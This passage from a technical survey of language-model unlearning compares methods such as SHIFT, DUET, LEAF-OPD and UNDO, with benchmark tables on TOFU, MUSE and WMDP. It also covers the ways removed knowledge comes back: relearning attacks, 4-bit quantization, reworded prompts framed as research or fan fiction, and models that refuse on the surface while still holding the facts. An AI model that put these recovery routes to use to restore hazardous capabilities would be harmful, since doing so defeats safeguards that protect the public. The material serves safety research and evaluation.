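| SHIFT | 0.019 | 0.633 |
| NPO + retain loss | 0.071 | 0.561 |
| UNDIAL | 0.094 | 0.542 |
| RMU | 0.111 | 0.477 |
| Gradient ascent + retain loss | 0.155 | 0.437 |

SHIFT's average forget quality corresponds to a p-value of about 0.009, which beats every rival, but TOFU's test can still usually distinguish SHIFT's models from the reference. Each main result comes from one training run, and the baselines ran at default settings. At twice the default learning rate, NPO came close to the reference on privacy leakage, the leak score from the 2026 retest of OBLIVIATE. NPO scored +8 and SHIFT scored −23, where −100 is no forgetting and positive values are over-forgetting. However, a developer without the reference cannot know which learning rate makes NPO stop forgetting at the right point.

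Longer training makes the differences between the methods clearer. When Luong and Chen doubled the training time, NPO settled at +24, a weighted form of gradient ascent climbed to +52, and SHIFT approached 0 without crossing it. UNDIAL's stable target kept it far from the reference, and it never got above −84.

The ablations support only part of the theory. The healing step reduced SHIFT's distance from the reference only at the higher learning rate, from 0.011 to 0.006. At the standard setting, the distance was 0.016 with healing and 0.015 without it. Raising the alternatives mattered far more, since a teacher that only lowered tokens ended at a distance of 0.060. The design also cannot be used for most real requests because it needs a checkpoint from just before the model read the text, which a developer who wants to remove the Harry Potter novels from Llama 2 does not have.

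### Four targets on the same news articles

The MUSE benchmark, whose book section Xu and colleagues used for their 2026 retest, also has a news section that allows a more direct comparison. Luong and Chen tested the first group of methods below, and Pang and colleagues tested the second, all on Llama 2 7B. Each score, out of 100, measures word overlap with the true text or answer.

| Method | Reciting forgotten articles | Questions on forgotten articles | Questions on retained articles |
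|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 57.9 | 64.4 | 55.5 |
| Retrained reference | 20.2 | 32.8 | 56.0 |
| SHIFT | 23.5 | 57.2 | 53.9 |
| UNDIAL | 13.8 | 13.0 | 20.4 |
| NPO + retain loss | 44.1 | 62.7 | 49.6 |
| *Tested by Pang and colleagues* | | | |
| Who's Harry Potter | 19.7 | 21.2 | 28.3 |
| LEAF-OPD | 5.2 | 25.6 | 32.5 |
| NPO + retain loss | 1.2 | 54.6 | 40.5 |
| Gradient ascent + retain loss | 4.9 | 27.5 | 6.7 |

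No method matches the reference in all three columns. SHIFT preserves nearly all the retained knowledge but closes less than a quarter of the gap on questions about the forgotten articles. LEAF-OPD and the Who's Harry Potter rule go past the reference on those questions but lose about half of their score on the retained ones. According to Pang and colleagues, the benchmark computes each Who's Harry Potter prediction directly from the original and reinforced models, without a student, so the rule's low score on retained articles comes from the teacher. The two rows for NPO differ widely on recitation (44.1 and 1.2), which shows how much a composite loss depends on its settings.

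### Whether the balancing weight disappears

DUET's loss is still a forget term plus a retain term, because its batches mix forget and retain questions. Zhong and colleagues present it as a single coherent objective that needs no λ, but the ratio of the two kinds of question, here 100 to 100, sets the weight between the terms. The change is that both terms compare logits from the same teacher, so they have the same units and a weight of 1 is a reasonable default.

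The trade-off itself has not gone away, as their own sweep of training settings shows:

| Learning rate and epochs | Harry Potter overlap | Overlap on retained questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 × 10⁻⁶, 3 epochs | 24.8 | 82.8 |
| 3 × 10⁻⁶, 3 epochs | 6.1 | 76.3 |
| 3 × 10⁻⁶, 5 epochs | 2.7 | 67.6 |
| 7 × 10⁻⁶, 3 epochs | 2.8 | 52.8 |

Training harder on this loss does not reproduce the teacher's behaviour. The teacher scores 4.5 on forgetting and 80.1 on retained knowledge, but the student overshoots it on forgetting and loses a third of the retained knowledge. The loss constrains only the student's prediction of the first token after each of 200 questions. Very different models can match those predictions, and larger updates move the student further in directions the loss does not constrain.

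The effect of adding a conventional retention term back to DUET is unclear. In one table, DUET with a KL term on the retain set forgets as well as before (an overlap of 6.2) but loses utility. In another, a method with the same description forgets almost nothing (30.3). Zhong and colleagues attribute the second result to a conflict between the KL term and the instructed teacher. The two results seem to come from different weights on the KL term, which they do not report.

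LEAF-OPD balances forgetting against retention by repeating the forget data. For TOFU, Pang and colleagues sampled the forget data 45 times as often as its size alone would dictate. With 40 forget questions and 3,960 others, this raises the share of forget questions from 1 to about 31 per cent, if they trained on the whole retain set. When they dropped the retain data, utility on Qwen3 8B fell from 0.642 to 0.017.

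SHIFT comes closest to the claim because Luong and Chen chose equal weights using one model and one forget set, then used them everywhere. At learning rates from 2 × 10⁻⁵ to 5 × 10⁻⁵, its privacy leakage stayed between −23 and +6, while most baselines ended between +40 and +57 at the top of that range. At 5 × 10⁻⁶, it was still −97. The target protects against training too long, but a developer still has to train for long enough. Some of the balancing has also moved into the targets, where α in *Who's Harry Potter?* and γ in UNDIAL control how much to suppress.

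### When the teacher still leaks

A student's unlearning is limited by its teacher's behaviour. Zhong and colleagues tested several poor teachers for DUET. A teacher instructed to give shorter answers, which has nothing to do with Harry Potter, left the student with an overlap of 27.6 on Harry Potter questions. A teacher instructed to refuse everything lowered this to 25.6 but also cut the overlap on retained questions to 50.5. A teacher unlearned by gradient ascent passed its damage on to the student, which scored 19.5 on Harry Potter and 42.9 on the retained questions. Averaging three teachers with differently worded refusals gave slightly worse forgetting than using the best one alone, possibly because their most likely opening words differ and averaging spreads the probability among them.

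A teacher can also leak while appearing to refuse perfectly. Pang and colleagues found that a model given an instruction refused politely when writing its own answer. But when they fed it the student's answer, which already contained part of the forgotten fact, the refusal faded after a token or two and the model continued the fact. To measure this, their supervision signal takes the log-probability of each token in a factual answer without the instruction, subtracts the log-probability with it, and averages the differences. A token whose probability falls from 0.9 to 0.01 contributes 4.5, and one that the instruction does not affect contributes 0. They accept a teacher if the average exceeds 1 over both the whole answer and its second half.

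Teachers that fail get a short repair. For TOFU, this was three epochs of refusal training on 20 questions about invented people. With Llama 2 7B, the student's overlap with the answers it was meant to forget was 0.736 after distillation from the weak teacher and 0.003 after distillation from the repaired one.

The weak teacher did less harm when Pang and colleagues reversed the KL divergence to put the teacher's distribution first, which brought the overlap to 0.039. Suppose the teacher gives a refusal word probability 0.9, the student gives it 0.001, and both put the rest on the forgotten name. The gradient on the refusal word's logit has magnitude 0.899 with the teacher first, but only about 0.009 with the student first, because it is then multiplied by the student's probability for that word. When only one or two tokens carry the correction, that factor of 100 determines whether the student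 learns from them.

Limiting the loss to the first token, where even the weak teacher's signal was strong, did not solve the problem. The overlap was 0.449 or 0.917, depending on the direction of the KL. DUET also trains on the first token alone and did well on Harry Potter, so its success may come from matching raw logits, or from the model and questions used.

The repaired teacher still retains the information to be forgotten. Without the instruction, its overlap with the forgotten answers is 0.93, and the student starts from the same weights. Telling DUET's student to ignore its instructions raises its overlap only from 6.0 to 7.3. But when Zhong and colleagues reworded the questions as research or as help with fan fiction, a language model acting as judge found the forgotten information in 35.6 per cent of the answers. The rate was 39.8 per cent for gradient ascent, whose overlap on the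 plain questions had been zero, and they report no rate for the original model, so the judge may be counting some wrong answers as leaks. A student that starts as a copy of the original may learn to refuse questions while retaining the information, which is the reason for distilling into new or deliberately damaged weights instead.

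## Distilling into a partly erased copy of the model

The students in the previous section all start as copies of a model that knows the material, and training only gives them a better target to match. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, found that this leaves the knowledge easy to recover even when the target is perfect. Their alternative, UNDO (Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs), suppresses a capability with an ordinary unlearning method, damages the weights of a copy of the suppressed model, and trains the damaged copy to match the suppressed model's outputs. They evaluate the result with a relearning test, in which an attacker trains the model further on the forget set.

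### A perfect match that relearns quickly

Lee and colleagues trained small models from scratch, which made it practical to also train reference models without the data to be unlearned. In the language task, the original model has 100 million weights and was trained on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, while the reference was trained only on the English. In the arithmetic task, a model with 300 million weights was trained on all four operations, mixed with English web text, while its reference was never trained on multiplication or division.

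They then trained two students to match the reference's predictions on both the retain and the forget data, using KL divergence as the loss. One student started as the original model and the other started from random weights. The loss approached zero for both, so both behaved almost exactly like the reference. They then attacked the models by training them on the forget data for 500 steps at each of ten learning rates, counting only the attacker's best result at every point. The student that started as the original model relearned much faster than the reference, while the student that started from random weights relearned about as slowly as the reference.

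Bruce Lee, the paper's first author, argues in a later essay, *Bitter Lessons from Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, that fine-tuning changes a network's weights very little. In his account, it disconnects the structure behind a capability from the output, and an attacker only has to reconnect it. Lee says he has no formal argument that this must happen, but a toy model with two weights shows how it can.

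Let the model's response to forget-set text be $a \cdot b$, where $a$ is the strength of an internal feature and $b$ connects that feature to the output. The original model has $a = 3$ and $b = 1$, so its response is 3. Fine-tuning towards a response of 0 with the loss $\tfrac12(ab)^2$ gives

$$\frac{da}{dt} = -ab^2,\qquad \frac{db}{dt} = -a^2b$$

At the start, $b$ falls three times as fast as $a$. The difference $a^2-b^2$ stays at 8 throughout, so when $b$ reaches 0, $a$ is still 2.83. A model that never learned the feature might have $a = 0.1$ and $b = 0$, which also gives a response of 0. If an attacker trains both models towards a response of 3, $b$ initially changes at a rate of $3a$, which is 8.5 for the fine-tuned model and 0.3 for the other. The fine-tuned model therefore starts to relearn 28 times as fast.

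### Starting from random weights

A developer has no retrained reference to copy, so Lee and colleagues next used an ordinary unlearned model as the teacher and distilled it into a randomly initialised student of the same size. They call this method Unlearn-and-Distill. They tried three ways to make the teacher: gradient ascent plus ordinary training on the retain set, RMU, and MaxEnt, which trains the model to spread probability evenly over the vocabulary on forget-set text.

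The MaxEnt teacher's loss on Korean rose from 3.47 to 12.38, close to the 12.45 that uniform guessing over the model's 256,000-token vocabulary would give. Its English loss rose only from 4.94 to 4.99. These are weak models, since a loss of 4.94 is a perplexity of about 140. In the arithmetic task, MaxEnt cut accuracy on multiplication and division from 86.8 to 1.3 per cent, but it also lowered accuracy on addition and subtraction from 87.5 to 79.5 per cent.

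The students relearned much more slowly than their teachers in both tasks, and some came close to the retrained reference. The weakest student was the one distilled from the RMU teacher in the arithmetic task. That teacher still got 6.8 per cent of the multiplication and division problems right and only about 62 per cent of the others, and Lee and colleagues think this poor trade-off between forgetting and retention explains the student's result.

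### Damaging a copy instead of starting over

Training a student from random weights takes about as many steps as the first training run did. UNDO reduces the work by keeping part of the suppressed model:

$$\theta_{\text{perturbed}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{suppressed}} + \alpha\beta N$$

$N$ is a set of random weights, drawn as they would be at the start of a training run. The number α, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old model to remove, and β scales the noise. At α = 0, the student is the same as the old model, and at α = β = 1, it is a new random model. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, an old weight of 0.050 and a random weight of −0.030 give a student weight of 0.4 × 0.050 − 0.06 × 0.030, or about 0.018.

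Most of the damage comes from shrinking the weights, despite the "noise" in the method's name. When Lee and colleagues varied α and β in the language task, α largely determined the robustness and the compute needed, and β made little difference except at very low α. In their WMDP experiments, they set β to 0, so they added no noise. SHIFT shrinks weights towards a base model, but UNDO targets knowledge acquired in pretraining, so it has to shrink them towards zero.

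In the toy model, shrinking with α = 0.6 reduces the hidden feature $a$ from 2.83 to 1.13. If the model also has a wanted ability with weights 3 and 1, both weights shrink by the same factor, so its response falls from 3 to 0.48. The teacher still responds with 3, so distillation restores this ability. On forget-set text, the teacher and student both respond with 0, so the loss is already zero and distillation leaves $a$ at 1.13. The attacker's initial rate is now 3.4 instead of 8.5.

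The student loses hidden knowledge because the damage affects everything, while distillation repairs only what appears in the teacher's outputs. In the toy example, 40 per cent of the hidden feature survives, which shows why partial damage gives partial robustness. In a real network, wanted and unwanted abilities share weights, so repairing the wanted ones may also restore some of the unwanted ones.

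Distillation plays almost opposite roles in a composite loss and in UNDO. In a composite loss, the usual KL term starts at zero and then resists the changes made by the forgetting term, so it helps preserve the structure that an attacker needs. OBLIVIATE's adapters preserve even more of that structure, because they leave every original weight matrix in place. In UNDO, the distillation loss starts large, has no forgetting term to oppose, and serves to rebuild abilities that the damage removed. The two uses can be combined, since a composite loss can produce the suppressed teacher in UNDO's first step, as it did in all of Lee and colleagues' experiments.

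### The dial between compute and robustness

Lee and colleagues tried values of α from 0.1 to 0.8 with β at 0.1. They distilled each student until it recovered at least 95 per cent of the teacher's performance on the retain set, or until it had passed once through the pretraining data. They measured robustness after the attack as

$$\frac{P_{\text{UNDO}}-P_{\text{unlearned only}}}{P_{\text{data filtering}}-P_{\text{unlearned only}}}$$

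where $P$ is performance on the forget task and "data filtering" means the retrained reference. Suppose an attack brings the unlearned model to 90 per cent accuracy, the reference to 50 and the UNDO model to 70. The UNDO model's robustness is then 50 per cent.

Robustness rose roughly in line with compute in the language task, where α = 0.2 already helped. In the arithmetic task, only α of at least 0.55 made a meaningful difference. Recovering from α = 0.6 took about 35 per cent of the pretraining corpus for language and 20 per cent for arithmetic. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the robustness of the retrained reference with 60 to 80 per cent of the compute.

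Those percentages are based on the number of training steps, so they leave out the compute needed to run the teacher during distillation. In the language task, however, each distillation step processed fewer texts than a pretraining step (240 instead of 400). UNDO's compute also comes on top of the original training run, so it saves compute only for a developer who has already trained a model and must choose between UNDO and retraining from scratch.

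The other claim is that UNDO needs labels for only 0.01 per cent of the pretraining data, the examples used in the unlearning step. Distillation uses far more text, but nobody has to sort it into harmful and harmless. This is an advantage over data filtering, which needs a decision on every document. However, the test was an easy case, because Korean is easy to tell from English and the few labelled examples represented the rest well.

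Lee and colleagues also compared UNDO, at α = 0.6, with six other methods after 0, 40 and 500 steps of relearning. One was UNDIAL, which distils into undamaged weights. Two others, SAM and RepNoise, aim at robustness. SAM finds weights where small changes barely affect the output, and RepNoise adds noise to internal activations. After 500 steps, models trained with either method had relearned much of what they had forgotten. UNDO had the best combination of retained performance and robustness in both tasks.

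### How far the never-trained model relearns

In the arithmetic task, even the retrained reference, which had never seen multiplication, reached 50 per cent accuracy under the attack. That attack used about 2 million tokens, roughly a quarter of them multiplication and division, and the language attack used about 8 million. A robustness of 100 per cent therefore means that relearning is as slow as learning for the first time, and an attacker with enough data will still succeed.

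OBLIVIATE's relearning test lacked this control. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) describes a test that separates recovery from new learning without a reference model. The researcher unlearns a set of facts, trains the model again on some of them, and measures whether the others return. The paper cites earlier work in which more than 88 per cent of the knowledge came back. The test suits separate facts, but it would not work for a skill such as multiplication, because practice on some problems teaches a model to solve others.

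### Gemma and WMDP

The most realistic experiment used Gemma-2-2B, an open model from Google with about 2 billion weights, and the biology and cybersecurity parts of WMDP. Lee and colleagues suppressed the knowledge with MaxEnt or RMU, then applied UNDO with α = 0.25. They distilled on 300 million tokens of web text, Wikipedia and synthetic conversations, whereas Google trained the model on 2 trillion tokens.

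The relearning attacks used several mixtures of data, question formats and sequence lengths. Some also shrank the model's weights slightly before relearning, which was especially effective against RepNoise. UNDO made both teachers more resistant in both subjects, but lowered MMLU accuracy by almost 5 points on average. Other methods reached a similar trade-off, so UNDO no longer had the clear lead it had on the smaller tasks.

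Stronger damage was not an option, as the MMLU scores after distillation show:

| α | MMLU accuracy after distillation |
|---|---|
| 0 (original model) | 55% |
| 0.25 | 49% |
| 0.35 | 37% |
| 0.6 | 25% |

At α = 0.6, which worked well in the language and arithmetic tasks, Gemma did no better than guessing. Lee and colleagues attribute this to too little distillation, since they used only 0.015 per cent as much text as the original training. That is plausible but untested. If Gemma needed the same 20 to 35 per cent of its corpus as the small models did, it would have to be distilled on 400 to 700 billion tokens, over a thousand times as many as they used. Their longest runs took about seven hours on one GPU, so at that speed the distillation would take roughly 9,000 to 16,000 GPU-hours. A large company could easily afford that for a model of this size, but the same fraction of a frontier model's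 training run would be very expensive.

### What the teacher's predictions can leak

Distillation can teach the student information that was filtered out of the training text, because the student learns from the teacher's whole distribution at every position, even on harmless text. In a forum discussion of *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, the researchers gave the example of a company with data centres in two places, one of them secret. A developer removes every sentence about the secret site but keeps a harmless sentence about the other. If the original model is the teacher, it will give both locations a high probability at the end of that sentence, and the student will learn both.

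In a preliminary experiment on simple stories, they removed the forget data from the distillation text but kept the original model as the teacher, and the student still did well on the forget data. The same procedure did work for Korean and English, where the forget data and the remaining text have little in common. They therefore unlearn before distilling, which changes the predictions that the student copies.

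This reduces the leak but may not close it. Suppose unlearning has cut the secret location's probability from 0.5 to 0.001, while other towns of similar size get 0.00001. The teacher will almost never name the secret location, but it still gives it a hundred times the probability of each of the other towns, and a student that closely matches the teacher's distribution will learn the same preference. The researchers accept that a capability can pass to the student in this way when suppression is weak. When they unlearned a small model's ability to tell stories about trees and then distilled the model, the student still relearned that ability quickly.

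Fabien, a commenter in the discussion, doubted that unlearning differs much from filtering. As he understands RMU, the model produces noise when a text looks harmful and otherwise behaves as before. On this view, the unlearned model implicitly classifies texts, and when it fails to recognise a dangerous passage, its predictions will leak as much as the original model's. A developer could instead train an explicit classifier on the same few labelled examples and use it to decide which predictions to replace with noise.

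One of the researchers replied that unlearning lets a developer inspect and correct the behaviour before distillation, whereas the effects of filtering appear only after training. Dangerous abilities may also come from combinations of harmless texts that no classifier would flag. Fabien argued that unlearning is shallow, so a model that refuses to help with a bioweapon may still predict the relevant pretraining documents well, and the student copies those predictions. Another of the researchers suspected that small differences on harmless text matter, but they had run no experiment on this. Fabien put his confidence at about 60 per cent. A developer can check for the problem he describes by measuring the teacher's loss on dangerous documents outside the forget set.

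### Cost, and the search for something cheaper

Fabien also objected that reaching even 50 per cent robustness took about 30 per cent of the compute for training from scratch, when he had hoped for near-perfect robustness at 1 per cent. The researchers answered that no such trade-off between compute and robustness had existed before and that the percentages should not be taken as fixed. They were surprised that distillation took about as much compute as pretraining, and suggested that their original models were undertrained or that they had chosen a poor temperature, a setting that flattens the teacher's predictions. Companies distil large models into smaller ones anyway, to make them cheaper to run, and for them the unlearning step would add little compute. Fabien conceded that an UNDO run using little compute could be a useful trial before a full distillation.

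The argument for new weights is stronger for full distillation into a randomly initialised student than for UNDO. Lee's essay draws on research into subliminal learning, in which a student picks up a teacher's traits from seemingly unrelated data, but only if both started from the same weights. A randomly initialised student is safe from this, but an UNDO student at α = 0.25 still contains each of its teacher's weights, scaled to three quarters. Lee considers sufficient damage necessary for robust unlearning, but not a guarantee of it.

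Both sides in the discussion thought that damaging only the weights tied to the unwanted capability could reduce the compute UNDO needs. One of the researchers expected this to work better for single facts than for something like deception, which probably involves many parts of the network. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) supports selective damage. It argues that the total distance a model's weights have moved poorly predicts resistance to relearning, because large changes may fall on weights that matter mainly for retained abilities. UNDO shrinks all weights by the same factor, so much of the compute it uses for repair probably goes to fixing damage that did nothing to remove the target capability.

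No test of UNDO on a model larger than Gemma-2-2B seems to have appeared by October 2026. Researchers that year have mostly tried to make unlearning robust without rebuilding the model, which Lee doubts can be done with little compute. *Not All Change Is Damage* (2026) adds a training stage to RMU on Llama 3.2 3B and reports less recovery of the unlearned knowledge on WMDP and MUSE, along with better learning of an unrelated new task. However, it compares the result with RMU alone, and Lee's doubt is about a harder standard, whether such a model relearns as slowly as one that never had the knowledge.

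## What these losses guarantee and what they do not

Lee and colleagues trained a student to match the retrained reference almost perfectly, but it still relearned the forgotten material quickly. A near-zero loss therefore does not guarantee that a model will resist relearning.

### What a loss of zero implies

Call the tokens before a prediction its context, and let $C$ be the set of all contexts in the forget and retain texts. Most of the losses with a floor have the following form, once one subtracts that floor:

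$$L(\theta)=\sum_{c\in C} w_c\,D_c\big(P_\theta(\cdot\mid c)\big),\qquad D_c\ge 0,\quad w_c>0$$

$D_c$ measures how far the model's prediction in context $c$ is from what the term asks for. A sum of terms that are never negative is zero only if every one of them is zero, so a loss of zero does guarantee something in each training context:

| Term | What zero implies in its training contexts |
|---|---|
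| Masked loss | The listed tokens have no probability. |
| NPO | The forget-set answer has no probability. |
| Distillation from a teacher | The student makes the teacher's prediction, including any leak. |
| World-fact loss | The student makes the original model's prediction, including its mistakes. |
| Training on listed facts (NEDS) | The listed answer has a probability of 1. |

OBLIVIATE's total never reaches zero in practice, because Xu and colleagues write the world-fact term as a cross-entropy, which stays above zero even for a perfect copy. The gradient ascent loss has no lower bound, so its total can hide damage. With equal weights, a total of −50 could come from an ascent term of −50 and no drift on the retain set, or from an ascent term of −60 and a drift of 10.

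A low loss guarantees much less than a loss of zero does. If the masked loss averages 0.05 per token and a name is a likely next token at only 5 per cent of positions, the loss at those positions can average 1.0, which corresponds to a probability of 0.63 on the names.

The loss does not constrain the model's predictions in contexts outside $C$. A model could have zero loss by looking up each prompt, giving the target prediction if the prompt is in $C$, and otherwise answering as the original would. Real networks generalise, which is why unlearning affects new questions at all, but the loss does not determine how far they generalise. The Harry Potter novels supply about 1.4 million contexts, a small fraction of the possible prompts. Llama 2's vocabulary allows about a billion prompts of just two tokens.

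Paraphrases and translations of forget-set questions are such outside contexts. The French edition calls Hogwarts "Poudlard", which GPT-4o might well leave off a list of target tokens drawn from English text. The loss also doesn't cover other facts that imply the forgotten one. It depends on the weights only through the model's predictions in $C$, so models with very different weights can have the same loss.

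Shah, Hu and Le (2025), in *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*, tested how much the wording of a prompt affects recall after unlearning. They used either the *Who's Harry Potter?* procedure or gradient ascent plus KL to unlearn Harry Potter or facts about US senators from four models with 2.7 to 13 billion weights. A language model then rewrote the prompts to ask the same questions while naming more of the closely connected people and things in the subject. The rewritten prompts raised the rate of correct answers from 11 to 69 per cent after the *Who's Harry Potter?* procedure, but lowered it from 13 to 4 per cent after ascent plus KL.

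The opposite edit, on prompts that already had many names, moved the rates the other way, from 74 to 12 per cent and from 37 to 62 per cent. An extra name can also be a clue, so the added information may explain part of the effect. Still, a tester who tries only one wording could reach the wrong conclusion about either method.

### Whether the model matches the retrained reference

TOFU's forget quality compares an unlearned model with the reference on a few fixed answers. Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth*, compare the two models on the answers that each would actually give. Their metric, FADE (Functional Alignment for Distributional Equivalence), adds the KL divergences in both directions:

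$$\text{FADE}=\text{KL}(p_{\text{reference}}\,\|\,p_{\text{unlearned}})+\text{KL}(p_{\text{unlearned}}\,\|\,p_{\text{reference}})$$

For language models, FADE is estimated by sampling 100 answers per question and comparing the probabilities that the unlearned model and the reference model assign to each answer. Suppose the reference was never trained on text about an author's father, and answers "videographer" with probability 0.50, "dermatologist" with 0.49 and "I don't know" with 0.01. An unlearned model that gives these answers probabilities of 0.60, 0.39 and 0.01 has a FADE of 0.04. One that answers "I don't know" with probability 0.98 and gives each profession 0.01 has a FADE of 8.2.

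Cho and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on TOFU, then used five methods, including gradient ascent and NPO, to remove 1, 5 or 10 per cent of its authors. Their baseline was the FADE between reference models trained with different random seeds. No method came close to it. NPO's FADE levelled off far above the baseline, and gradient ascent moved further from the reference during training, with or without a retain loss. A third method, which uses a bounded hinge loss, had near-perfect forget quality and good utility on the 10 per cent task but still did not match the reference.

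When asked about the profession of an invented author's father, three reference models assigned the answer "a professional videographer" probabilities of about 0.30, 0.06 and 0.002, so even reference models differ a good deal on a single sentence. The probability was far lower after unlearning, at about 10⁻¹¹ with NPO and about 10⁻⁸⁰⁶ with gradient ascent. After gradient ascent, the model repeated the word "narratives" instead.

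Forget quality can also improve while the model forgets nothing. After gradient ascent on 1 per cent of TOFU's authors, the base-10 logarithm of forget quality rose from −20.73 to −5.03, yet the model still recited the answers word for word in the examples that Cho and colleagues print. When they replaced TOFU's paraphrased answers with the original wording, the figure was −31.05. A value of −5.03 still clearly fails the usual threshold of 0.05 (about −1.30 on this scale), so the example mainly shows that comparing two failing scores can be misleading.

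The contrast is sharpest in image generators. Cho and colleagues used four methods to remove three painters' styles from Stable Diffusion. For two of the methods, a classifier failed to recognise the removed style in 98 to 100 per cent of the images. Yet FADE rose after unlearning for every method and every style, in the worst case from 86.0 to 341.5, while two reference models differed by about 1. For images, FADE is approximated from the models' denoising errors, but a gap that large is unlikely to be an artefact.

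FADE needs a retrained reference model, so a developer can use it on test beds but not on a real removal request. It also penalises refusals, so it is unsuitable for evaluating the removal of dangerous knowledge, where the developer wants the model to refuse. Cho and colleagues did not test OBLIVIATE, but its average loss of about 37 per token on the removed TOFU authors suggests that it would score badly on FADE.

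There may also be a limit to how well such methods can work. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025) attributes part of the inconsistency among unlearned models to path dependence, meaning that the result depends on the course of training. Two models that read the same texts in different orders may need different updates to reach their references, but a loss computed on the forget and retain sets contains no record of that order.

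### Whether the forgetting lasts

*Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2025) examines whether each unlearned model lost abilities it was meant to retain, and whether brief further training brings the forgotten material back. Ideally, a model keeps those abilities and never regains the forgotten material. All four OBLIVIATE authors are among the paper's eight, but OBLIVIATE is not among the ten methods it lists.

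Their main experiments tested unlearning of scientific abstracts and program code in Yi-6B, an open model with 6 billion weights. After a single unlearning request, gradient ascent plus KL lowered accuracy on the forget set from 78.9 per cent to between 66 and 71 per cent, depending on the learning rate. One pass of training on the forget set then brought it back to about 77 per cent. The model's internal activations barely changed at any stage.

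They then sent 100 requests one after another, as a company might receive them. The table shows the results for plain gradient ascent. "Drift" is the distance between the model's activations on forget-set text and the original model's, averaged over all layers.

| Learning rate | Forget / retain accuracy after unlearning | After relearning | Drift after unlearning / relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
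| Original model | 78.9 / 65.5 | – | 0 |
| 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 16.8 / 14.4 | 80.8 / 65.2 | 9.6 / 2.1 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 9.1 / 6.2 | 80.0 / 65.0 | 11.5 / 1.4 |
| 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.0 / 0.0 | 2.1 / 1.8 | 133.2 / 104.6 |

The first two models seemed badly damaged, but relearning restored them completely. At the highest learning rate, the model permanently lost both the targeted knowledge and everything else. Accuracy after unlearning barely distinguishes these outcomes, but drift does. Xu and colleagues explain that small weight changes near the output can ruin predictions while leaving the features inside the network intact.

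The membership test was misleading here as well. At the highest learning rate, its score fell from 70.8 to 26.1 (50 is chance) and rose to 74.5 after relearning, even though the model could answer almost nothing by then. The test measures how well the model's probabilities separate the two sets of texts, and its probabilities for the forget set had recovered faster than those for the other set.

Xu and colleagues found one candidate for the ideal outcome, which they call only "seemingly irreversible". They combined gradient ascent and a retain loss with a method that updates only the most influential weights. This cut forget accuracy to 27.8 per cent and retain accuracy to 51.4, and training on unrelated data brought forget accuracy back only to 31.5. But the relearning data left out the forget set, and in the main experiments training on a tenth of that set had been enough to restore performance.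 Retain accuracy was also down by 14 points.

The drift figures also make it unlikely that the recovery was entirely new learning, because there is no particular reason to expect a model that learned the texts afresh to return so close to its original activations.

Quantizing a model can also bring back unlearned knowledge, without further training. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) made models unlearn news articles and the Harry Potter novels, then quantized the models. Methods with a retention term left an average of 21 per cent of the targeted knowledge at full precision and 83 per cent after 4-bit quantization. The table shows how closely the models could recite the novels.

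| Model | Full precision | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 99.8 | 99.0 | 85.3 |
| Retrained reference | 14.3 | – | 13.6 |
| Gradient ascent + KL | 13.0 | 12.4 | 75.6 |
| NPO + KL | 12.4 | 11.7 | 70.9 |
| NPO + retain loss | 0.4 | 0.9 | 66.0 |
| Gradient ascent + retain loss | 0.0 | 0.8 | 17.9 |
| Gradient ascent alone | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Quantization replaces each weight with the nearest multiple of a step size $\Delta = \max|w|/2^{N-1}$, where $N$ is the number of bits. If the largest weight is 200, the step is 25 with 4 bits and about 1.56 with 8. Suppose unlearning changes a weight from 10 to 12. With 4 bits, both values round to 0, so the change disappears. With 8 bits, they round to 9.4 and 12.5, so the change remains.

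The retention term is part of the reason unlearned knowledge can return after 4-bit rounding. It keeps the weights near their old values, as does the small learning rate that most unlearning papers use, and this preserves the knowledge along with the model's other abilities. Gradient ascent alone still produced no recitation after rounding, because it had destroyed the model. Zhang and colleagues propose a much higher learning rate, applied only to the parts of the network with the largest forgetting gradients. With this change, a model trained with NPO plus a retain loss still recited nothing after 4-bit rounding, but one trained with gradient ascent plus a retain loss fell from 35.1 to 0.2 per cent on TruthfulQA, the set of factual questions.

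### Whether related facts give the answer back

A model can lose a fact and still work it out. If it no longer recalls that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings but knows that Arthur is the father of both, one step of reasoning recovers the answer. Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, build this into the definition of unlearning. A fact $e$ counts as unlearned if

$$f(G,e)\le\gamma$$

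where $G$ is the graph of facts that the model still holds, $f$ scores how well a capable reasoner can infer $e$ from them, and γ is the most that the developer will tolerate. To estimate $G$, they take candidate facts from a reference such as Wikidata, ask the unlearned model whether each is true, and keep those it affirms with enough confidence. A stronger language model, which they calibrated against human judges, then tries to infer the deleted fact. They conclude that the usual tests overestimate forgetting, and that even related facts the model holds with low confidence can give the target away.

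Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, use this idea to choose the forget set. They search the model for chains of facts that lead to the target. Among the sets of facts that would break every chain, they pick the one in which the model has the lowest total confidence. If a chain consists of "Arthur is Ron's father" (confidence 0.9) and "Arthur is Ginny's father" (0.8), removing the second fact is enough to break it. An existing loss such as NPO then suppresses the target and the chosen facts together.

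They tested this on 100 Harry Potter facts in each of two recent open models. The table gives the results for NPO plus a retain loss. For "chains broken", a chain scores 1 if the model now gets any of the chain's facts wrong. Otherwise, its score is the proportional fall in the model's confidence in the weakest link. "Nearby facts" is the share of neighbouring facts on which the model's answer did not change.

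| Model | What the loss suppresses | Chains broken | Nearby facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | Target only | 0.555 | 0.948 |
| | Target and all supporting facts | 0.947 | 0.613 |
| | Target and cheapest cut | 0.883 | 0.891 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Target only | 0.387 | 0.926 |
| | Target and all supporting facts | 0.999 | 0.196 |
| | Target and cheapest cut | 0.583 | 0.844 |

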